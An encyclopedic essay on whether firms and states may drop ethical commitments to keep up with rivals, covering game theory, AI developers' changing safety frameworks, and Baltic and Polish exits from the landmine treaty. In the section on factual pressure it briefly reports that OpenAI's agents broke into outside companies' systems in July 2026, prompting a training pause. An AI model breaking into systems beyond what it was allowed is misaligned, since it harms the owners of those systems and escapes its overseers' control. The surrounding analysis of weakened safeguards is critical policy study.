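# Competitive pressure on ethical commitments: whether firms and states should give up restraint to keep up with rivals

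## The question and its terms

Competitive pressure on ethical commitments arises when a company or a state has promised not to do something, a rival has made no such promise, and keeping the promise may mean losing a contract or a war. Philosophers and soldiers have long argued over the military version. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence now say they face a commercial version.

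On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for it. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their claim that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". There is dispute about how strong that pressure is and what it would excuse.

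Amodei and Pachocki work for frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many of the promises at issue are in these companies' safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

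### Commitments, exceptions and races

A commitment is a public promise to do or refrain from something even when breaking the promise would bring an advantage. A company that forgoes a product nobody would buy has not made a commitment, because selling the product would bring it no advantage.

A unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. A conditional commitment holds only while rivals keep a comparable one, so a company that drops it after a rival drops its own breaks no promise, provided it stated the condition at the outset. One weakness of conditional commitments is that two companies that each promise to slow down if the other does can both keep their word indefinitely without slowing down.

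An emergency exception is a clause or doctrine that suspends a commitment when a defined danger arises. Formally, the danger triggers the exception, but a rival's conduct can be treated as that danger. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) recalls the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates treated Soviet progress as the emergency, arguing that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

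A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or may do so, until all are worse off. It can start before anyone has lowered a standard, because fear that a rival will do so is enough. The idea has roots in American corporate law, where Justice Louis Brandeis complained in a 1933 dissent that states were competing to offer companies the loosest rules. In a race to the top, rivals copy one competitor's higher standards to win staff, customers or trust.

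### Two games that look alike

In the 1960s, professional ice hockey players knew that skating without a helmet was dangerous, but most did it anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling turned this into a well-known puzzle. As a writer in the Taipei Times (2005) summarised it, players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule requiring helmets. EconPort, an economics teaching site, quotes a player from a 1969 issue of Newsweek who said, "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

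He might have had either of two reasons, which would lead him to different choices if every other player already wore a helmet.

Suppose a hockey player would take his helmet off to see and hear slightly better than his opponents, an edge he values above his own safety. He then does better without a helmet whatever the others do, and so does each of them, though all would rather everyone wore helmets than no one did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by cutting standards whatever the other does, though both prefer that neither cuts. The name comes from a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent. EconPort treats the hockey case as a prisoner's dilemma.

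Now suppose he would keep his helmet on if everyone else wore one. He goes without it today only because being the only one in a helmet would make him look scared. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep its standards if it trusts the other to do the same, and to cut them otherwise. Many writers call it a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

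A spectator could not tell which of the two games the players were in, because in both they skate without helmets and vote for the rule requiring them.

The remedies for the two games still differ. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who learns that everyone else will wear a helmet still takes his own off, so he needs a referee who will bench him for it. In the assurance game, a credible promise from the other players may be enough. Enforcement works in both games. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, which is an assurance game. Trust takes fewer resources than enforcement, but it works only in the assurance game.

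Restraint can be hard to secure even when every player would prefer that all show it. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008) sets out a game with many players, described by the economist Amartya Sen in 1967, in which restraint is a player's best choice only if all the others show it. One expected holdout therefore undoes the arrangement. It also matters how much a player would lose by trusting wrongly. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions highly. Some holdouts also do more harm than free riders. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Philip Pettit, one party keeps its weapons while all the others disarm. It can then subjugate them, leaving them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A similar fear seems to lie behind the claim that a careful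 AI company or country cannot risk slowing down alone.

The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies that label to the frontier developers. Two academic papers about racing dispute it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is dangerous enough to count as an assurance game. The disagreement is about how good it would be to win. Racing is the best move against a restrained rival if the sole racer gets a decisive lead and survives to benefit from it, but not if the likely result is a catastrophe.

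Public statements do little to settle this. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. A company that had kept up its pace only because it distrusted its rivals would endorse a general slowdown, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, just as the bareheaded players voted for helmets. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know what each company would do once it was sure that the others had slowed, and an endorsement does not show that.

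There are also reasons to be cautious about both labels. Players who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's breaches, and Jervis analyses an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in terms much like those of the stag hunt. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (2014) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts between states that scholars have used them to explain. The structure may also vary by issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, models a contest over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That division is plausible, but the researchers chose the preferences in the weapons scenario themselves rather than observing them in an actual defence ministry.

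### A fact, a permission and a judge

When an executive says that no company can slow down alone without falling behind, listeners tend to hear three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that competition forces standards down, that it is therefore permissible to lower them, and that the company is entitled to judge when the situation is serious enough to justify lowering them.

Whether, and how far, competition forces standards down is a factual question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had paused model training after its agents broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first and most expensive training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks from November. Smaller-scale research continued and made up part of the lost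 time. The claim that no lab can slow down alone is therefore false for a delay of a few weeks, though it may still be true for a delay of a year.

People can also convince themselves that a step is necessary by overlooking an alternative. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building one after comparing what would happen if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

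Whether a firm or state may yield to competitive pressure is a moral question, and facts about the pressure do not settle it. Someone can agree that a careful firm will lose business to a careless one and still think the careful firm should accept the loss. The helmet example is misleading here because a player without a helmet mainly risks his own head, whereas an AI company or an army that lowers its standards endangers other people, who have no say in the decision. Lowering standards can therefore be the best choice for every competitor and still wrong those people.

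Another question is who may declare an emergency. In the hydrogen bomb dispute, the two camps disagreed about how large the American margin of safety was, and a sincere person could have held either view. Agreeing on an exception in principle would not have settled whether it applied. Someone has to decide, and if the party that gains from suspending the rule decides alone, the rule restrains very little. A frontier developer that writes and interprets its own safety framework is in that position, as is a government that keeps its evidence secret.

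### Why firms and states differ

The National Hockey League eventually settled the helmet question by requiring every new player to wear one from the start of the 1979–80 season. The last player without a helmet retired after the 1996–97 season. Firms are in much the same position as the players were, because a legislature can bind them and their rivals at the same time.

States mostly have no institution above them to make and enforce international law. Jervis argues that, as a result, a policy that would reward everyone if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. He adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival has to ask whether the next government will keep a promise as well as whether the present one means it. While a firm that restrains itself and loses may go bankrupt, Jervis writes that an exploited state can ultimately lose its sovereignty.

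Firms may still have no easy way out, because a legislator may not want to act. EconPort explains that hockey's team owners long saw no reason for a helmet rule, because they worried that players who looked alike would be harder to market. A government may even push firms to give up restraint. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused two military uses of its technology.

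Frontier developers also have rivals at home and abroad. An American statute can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not apply to a developer training models in China, and Axios found that American labs and policymakers feared slowing down alone would give China the lead. "Our rivals would not stop" is therefore a different claim depending on which rivals the speaker means. If they are domestic, the natural reply is to ask for a law, but that reply is much weaker if they are foreign, and the company's position then starts to resemble a state's.

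### The answers on offer

One answer is to match the rival, on the grounds that restraint nobody else shares gives away the advantage and protects no one. Another is to keep the commitment but allow a narrow exception for a grave danger defined in advance. The third is to keep the commitment and accept the consequences, even defeat.

A fourth answer is to remove the choice by binding everyone at once, through legislation or a treaty. Amodei argued for this in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, writing that only law could secure compliance across the industry. Such a rule would work whichever game the companies are in, provided that somebody enforces it. But it invites suspicion when the companies themselves propose it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, believes that many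 in the industry hold their safety views sincerely, but he points out that the large American labs are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Rules that slowed those competitors would benefit the labs commercially. That is a reason to read any draft rules closely, though it hardly shows that they would be bad.

Binding everyone also takes time and may fail. Until it succeeds, a company or government whose rival has promised nothing still has to choose among the other three options.

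## The case for matching rivals: AI companies

A company can give up a safeguard because its rivals have none and still believe that the danger is serious. What it needs is an argument that somebody less careful will build the dangerous thing anyway. Anthropic made that argument in its safety framework. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so one company's restraint will not prevent the harm.
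2. If a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
3. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic concluded from this that it could not commit on its own to the strictest safeguards. It added that the situation it described had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

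A company that accepted only the first premise could still keep its promise. It would lose business and prevent nothing, but it would not add to the danger. If it also accepted the second premise, it would believe that keeping the promise does harm, and so it would have something close to a duty to break it.

Version 3.0 of the policy put this reasoning at its centre. Holden Karnofsky led its development at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by a leading company could, in some circumstances, frighten governments into acting, but he worries about a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case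 that the risk was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in that zone would look alarmist and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky also denies that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would see an opportunity too. His claim depends on whether those companies would want a general slowdown if someone could enforce it. If they would not, there is no agreement that every company would prefer to the race, and "collective action problem", the term Anthropic uses in its policy, is too hopeful a description.

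### How the exception grew

Anthropic began by rejecting much of this argument. The first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter measures than the one below. ASL-3, for example, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required Anthropic to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

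In a footnote, Anthropic said it could move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find anyway. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Williams and Freund quote one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it. The exception applied only if AI could help stop it.

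The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, retained the promise and specified the steps involved. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and no interim measures were adequate, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not secure.

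The exception had meanwhile become much wider. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was going to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was on track to do so imminently, without "equivalent" safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

Suppose a well-meaning competitor releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, and its filters are weaker than Anthropic's. The 2023 example does not fit this case, because the competitor is not clearly a bad actor and no catastrophe is imminent. The 2024 wording could cover it, which would extend the exception from bad actors to ordinary business rivals.

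Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were by then conditional in principle. But the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The condition was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be unilateral.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. It separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Several of the stronger measures moved to the industry recommendations, including RAND Security Level 4, a security standard that would protect a model's weights against theft by states.

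The default changed as well. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the weaker safeguards now apply instead of the strict ones.

### What Anthropic still promises

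Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Whatever its rivals do, it promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include security controls and classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also has to keep an officer in charge of the policy, let staff report violations anonymously and hire an outsider about once a year to check that it followed its main procedures.

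Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic has to assess the overall risk in each report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains such decisions in a structured way.

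The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which Anthropic publicly grades itself. The company says these goals are not hard commitments. One of the first was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 April that it had done so and had set more detailed goals for them. This is some progress, but starting a research project is much easier than reaching the security level that the old policy would have required.

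Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, roughly doubling its pace. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The third promise isn't limited to highly capable models. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not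 necessarily by delaying anything.

The first two promises leave a gap. Anthropic could have two close competitors, one with excellent safeguards and the other with poor ones. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic would not be alone in the lead, and the second would not apply because not all of its competitors would be safe. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from a binding duty to wait, just as one expected holdout can undo restraint in Sen's game with many players.

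Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. In the intervening versions, the company let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It also redefined some of the capability thresholds and narrowed the group of employees who must receive unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It did not restore the pause commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but a company has that freedom without any policy. The old commitment was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

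### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allowed the company to lower its own requirements in any area where another developer produced a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. High capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capabilities create new kinds of threat with no ready precedent.

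OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, put four conditions on this. OpenAI would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

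In the framework itself, OpenAI also undertook to share information that would support the last claim.

This clause was stricter in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 clause. Anthropic's clause could release the company from its safeguards when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI had to confirm that the rival had already passed it. The duty to announce the change also matters because it gives outsiders a chance to dispute the company's reading of the facts.

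However, the conditions may have been easier to avoid than they look. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said the group would consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and any public evidence of how well protected they were. The framework made this part of the ordinary review and did not tie it to the four conditions. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

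### What marginal risk measures

Both companies rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a company's model adds to what rivals' models already cause. A company can be right that its marginal risk is low even when the total risk the public faces from all the models is alarming. Anthropic accepts this and has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is limited.

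If companies measure themselves against the worst performer, safeguards can decline across the industry. Suppose that, on an invented 100-point scale of safeguards, the laxest of three companies scores 40 and the other two score 80. If the other two only have to stay above the laxest, both may fall to 45. If the laxest then drops to 30, they may follow it down to 35. The two could truthfully claim throughout to be safer than the laxest, even as the average score fell from about 67 to 33.

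OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk ought to stop this slide. It would work best if the company compared its safeguards with those everyone had at the beginning, because a company that compares each step with what its rivals are doing at that moment may find every step small. And if the laxest company improves or goes out of business, the other two are left with the weakest safeguards on the market, which they chose because somebody else's were worse.

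How much a company's own safeguards matter depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model and will look for the one that is easiest to misuse. If an equally capable model with a score of 40 is available, another company's drop from 80 to 45 may make little difference to him. The first premise, that one company's restraint will not prevent the harm, is most plausible in such cases.

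Accidents are different because each company can cause its own. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one company cuts its own chance to 2 per cent and the others change nothing, the total falls to about 21 per cent. That risk may still be unacceptable, but the company has reduced the total without the others following its example.

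OpenAI's framework distinguished between harm caused by a malicious user and harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. Its clause on marginal risk did not, but should have, because a rival's weak safeguards give a company a much better excuse for loosening its own when the danger is a malicious user than when it is a misaligned model.

The same arithmetic gives more support to the second premise, that a pause shifts influence to less careful rivals. If the company with the 2 per cent risk stopped work altogether, the total risk would rise as long as the pause raised each rival's chance of an accident from 10 to about 11 per cent, perhaps because the rivals won its customers and trained models faster. A defender of the argument could reasonably expect an increase that small.

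If the company had first lowered its safeguards to match its rivals, its own risk would also have been 10 per cent. Its withdrawal would then increase the total risk only if each rival's risk rose to nearly 15 per cent. A company's withdrawal therefore does less harm if it has already copied its careless rivals. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The argument mainly supports staying in the race, and it supports lowering safeguards only as far as that requires.

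People disagree about how far that is. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that some of the highest security standards are not currently possible, and Anthropic has concluded that meeting some of its old commitments on its own would be too burdensome to be practical. If so, a company that insisted on them would have to stop for a long time. Many other safeguards are far less burdensome, and the argument doesn't justify dropping them.

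### Who counts as the careful company

Other AI companies can make the same argument as Anthropic. Three companies can each believe it is the most careful of the three. If they all follow the argument, they will all carry on, although at most one of them is right. Each can then cite the other two as proof that stopping would have been useless.

An argument may be sound for one company even if others misuse it, but a company that publishes the argument makes it easier for others to use. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, many of which modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They worry that some will cite the 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

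Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it. He may be right about long pauses, but companies have since shown they will accept short ones. The weakened protocols that Iowa Public Radio reported fit the pattern that worried Williams and Freund, but they do not show whether the companies were following Anthropic, reacting to another rival or retreating for their own reasons.

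A company deciding whether to relax its safeguards to match rivals has a financial stake in the answer. It has to judge how dangerous its own model is and how good its competitors' safeguards are, often with little information about those safeguards. Being too cautious would reduce its revenue, while the harm from being too lax would fall mostly on other people, so even a sincere company has an incentive to relax its safeguards.

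Anthropic has tried to deal with this by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. But Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The company hopes to make such reviews routine. Williams and Freund argue that until it does, it will largely be assessing itself.

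Defenders of version 3.0 have a good point about the old policy. Declaring a model dangerous would have forced Anthropic to pause, so everyone involved had a reason not to do it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Without the automatic pause, Anthropic's staff can report a high risk more freely, but the report has less effect on what the company does. Some incentive to understate risk also remains, because a company that admits the total risk is high has a reason to find that its own share is low.

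### An unkept promise or an honest retreat

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused when the time came and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice.

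They reason partly that Anthropic was already unlikely to pause. If they were right, the promise protected the public less than it appeared to. It could even have done harm, since legislators who believe a company will pause voluntarily have less reason to require it by law.

Still, Anthropic was late in being honest. Williams and Freund acknowledge that it let people believe the commitment was binding without correcting them, and that some have lost trust in its promises because of this. Karnofsky concedes that the company was responsible for the impression. Retreating openly from a commitment is better than doing so secretly, but it is also evidence about whether the company will keep its next promises when they become hard to keep.

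Being candid about a model's risks does not make the model safer, either. Because a pause would have hurt Anthropic, it would have been a believable sign that the company thought the danger was real. Williams and Freund doubt that people would react the same way to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Readers could reasonably wonder how worried the company was if it carried on.

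The three options also leave out a fourth, which Williams and Freund suggest elsewhere in their assessment. Anthropic could have dropped the promises it thought impossible to keep and made more of the easier ones unconditional. It might have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. None of these commitments would have forced it to stop while its competitors went on. The argument about rivals explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but not why it wouldn't commit to a minimum safety budget.

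A company that believes no company can keep the risk low by itself has a strong reason to want a law. Williams and Freund, writing in early 2026, thought Anthropic was doing less for regulation than its own reasoning required, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. Amodei has since called for legislation that would bind the whole industry. Anthropic would show more commitment to regulation by supporting rules that oblige it to do things it has stopped promising to do alone, such as securing its most dangerous models against theft by states, than by supporting rules it already meets, which would require little change.

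## The case for matching rivals: states

States have no legislature above them to bind a hostile neighbour, so a government can argue that it must match that neighbour or risk its country's survival. Lithuania's diplomats made this case in Geneva on 2 December 2025, when they explained their country's withdrawal from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines to the other members. Lithuania (2025) said that any state's first duty is to protect its citizens. It said it had joined in 2003 believing that diplomacy and disarmament could guarantee peace in Europe, but Russia's war against Ukraine had shattered that belief. "Humanitarian aspirations cannot substitute for credible defence and deterrence", it said, and a country must defend its values, sometimes literally.

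The duty to citizens matters because they suffer most of the consequences of their government's scruples. A pacifist may choose to die rather than fight, but a cabinet that makes this choice makes it for millions of people who may disagree. The appeal to values is a reply to the objection that survival isn't everything. If a democracy falls to a regime that respects no limits in war, nobody will be left to keep the limits the democracy observed, and its restraint will have helped to reduce restraint in the world.

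This argument is stronger than the one AI companies make, since a bankrupt company's staff and customers can go elsewhere. But it is about conquest, so it doesn't follow that a state may drop a rule whenever the rule puts it at some disadvantage. It is hard to tell which rules would lead to a country's defeat if it kept them.

### Necessity on trial

German soldiers and lawyers once expressed the unlimited version of the argument in the maxim *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier*, roughly "the necessities of war come before the customs of war." Under this doctrine, known as Kriegsraison, an army could set aside the laws of war when its military needs were pressing enough.

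In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the argument that military necessity excuses breaking the rules of war. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that Wilhelm List and other German generals who had commanded in the Balkans and Norway pleaded necessity for killing civilians and destroying villages. List had too few troops to control the resistance in Yugoslavia and Greece. He asked for more, but the High Command told him to use harsher measures instead. The judges did not dispute the shortage. They ruled that he could have limited his operations or withdrawn, because an army must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

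Military necessity was still a defence where a rule allowed for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 banned the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it, and another defendant, Lothar Rendulic, relied on that exception. In late 1944 his army retreated into Finnmark, in northern Norway, removed nearly all the inhabitants and destroyed the housing, roads and ports to hinder a Russian pursuit. The Russians did not follow in the strength he expected. The tribunal did not decide whether the destruction had been necessary, but acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have believed at the time that it was. An exception that depends on honest belief can excuse a great deal, even when its drafters meant it to be narrow.

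Obeying the rules also gives people only as much protection as the rules require. The same judges accepted that an occupier could shoot hostages as a last resort, and the Geneva Conventions did not outlaw hostage-taking until the following year.

Another American tribunal explained why necessity could not serve as a general excuse. It was trying Alfried Krupp and other managers of the Krupp arms firm, who had plundered factories in occupied Europe and argued that the German war economy had been in a great emergency. According to the extracts in *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, a casebook entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the judges replied that the rules of war "comprise the law for such emergency". They reasoned that the statesmen who wrote the rules knew one side always loses, and that there would be no rules if each side could set them aside when it judged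 its own position critical. The judges also rejected the claim that government pressure had left the firm no choice but to use slave labour, since Krupp would probably have lost only his plant, and his colleagues only their posts, if they had refused.

The ICRC's editors ask whether the Krupp ruling is consistent with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open whether their use could be lawful in extreme self-defence "in which the very survival of a State is at stake". Such a case is close to what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, and is much narrower than the plea the generals had used to make up for a shortage of troops.

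### Leaving the landmine treaty

A state that no longer wants to be bound by a treaty's rule can leave the treaty instead of breaking the rule, as five European states did in the winter of 2025–26.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. By July 2025, 166 countries had ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Russia, China and the United States had not joined.

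Lithuania first left a different treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In its official notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024), it said it had signed in December 2008 partly to set an example, hoping that every other state in the region would join. It had never produced, stockpiled or used the weapons. Russia then used them widely in Ukraine, and Lithuania concluded that its hopes had failed. It gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025, promising to buy newer munitions with self-destruct features.

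Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that their countries would also leave the Ottawa Convention, Baltic Sentinel reports in *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland took two more weeks to consider leaving. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

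Poland's explanation comes closest to a pure argument for matching rivals. Its government wrote that staying in the treaty put it at "a grave disadvantage", because hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Lithuania, which gave the most military detail, expected mines to restrict an invader's movements, reinforce lines of physical barriers and wear down enemy troops' discipline (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Latvia had destroyed its last stockpiled mines by 2010, yet it argued that alternatives could not replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Finland wanted to be ready for long, large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Estonia called its exit "a limited and proportionate response to an acute and ongoing threat" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025).

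All except Finland promised in their notices to keep obeying the rest of the law of war. Lithuania promised to fence and mark its minefields, keep records of them and start clearing them once active hostilities ended.

Poland complained that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines bound it but not Russia, yet this was already true when Poland ratified the treaty in 2012. Since then, Poland has come to see a greater danger of invasion. If mines help to stop an invading army, they help whether or not that army lays its own. Russia's conduct therefore matters mainly as evidence that it might attack, and the case for leaving the treaty depends on how useful the mines would be.

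The withdrawing states have a point in their favour that AI companies lack, because they plan to defend their own territory and many of the people at risk from the mines would be citizens who can vote the government out. Others, however, would be too young to vote. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that civilians made up 90 per cent of recorded casualties in 2024 and that almost half of those civilians were children.

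### The spiral and the exit clause

Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by the 22MSP President*, expressed the treaty presidency's deep regret at the Baltic withdrawal notices and noted that no member had withdrawn before. Japan held the presidency at the time. The ICRC objected that abandoning such rules because an adversary ignores them leads to "a dangerous downward spiral" that harms civilians.

Lithuania left one treaty, four governments announced that they would leave another, and Finland followed. That order is consistent with a spiral, but these countries were following their allies, and they all had the same reason to fear the same neighbour. They might have acted at about the same time even if none of them had been watching the others.

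Other critics objected to the timing. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that states which join such treaties in peacetime and leave when war threatens seriously undermine the law of war (*UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw*). Mines Action Canada (2025) quotes Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, who called it "remarkably bad faith".

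Calling the withdrawals bad faith seems too strong, because the five states used a right that the treaty gave them. Article 20 lets any member withdraw on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months expire remains a member until the conflict ends. A state that expects a war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the fighting starts. Critics of hasty exceptions would normally recommend waiting until the danger is undeniable, but that could have left Poland or Estonia unable to leave until the war ended.

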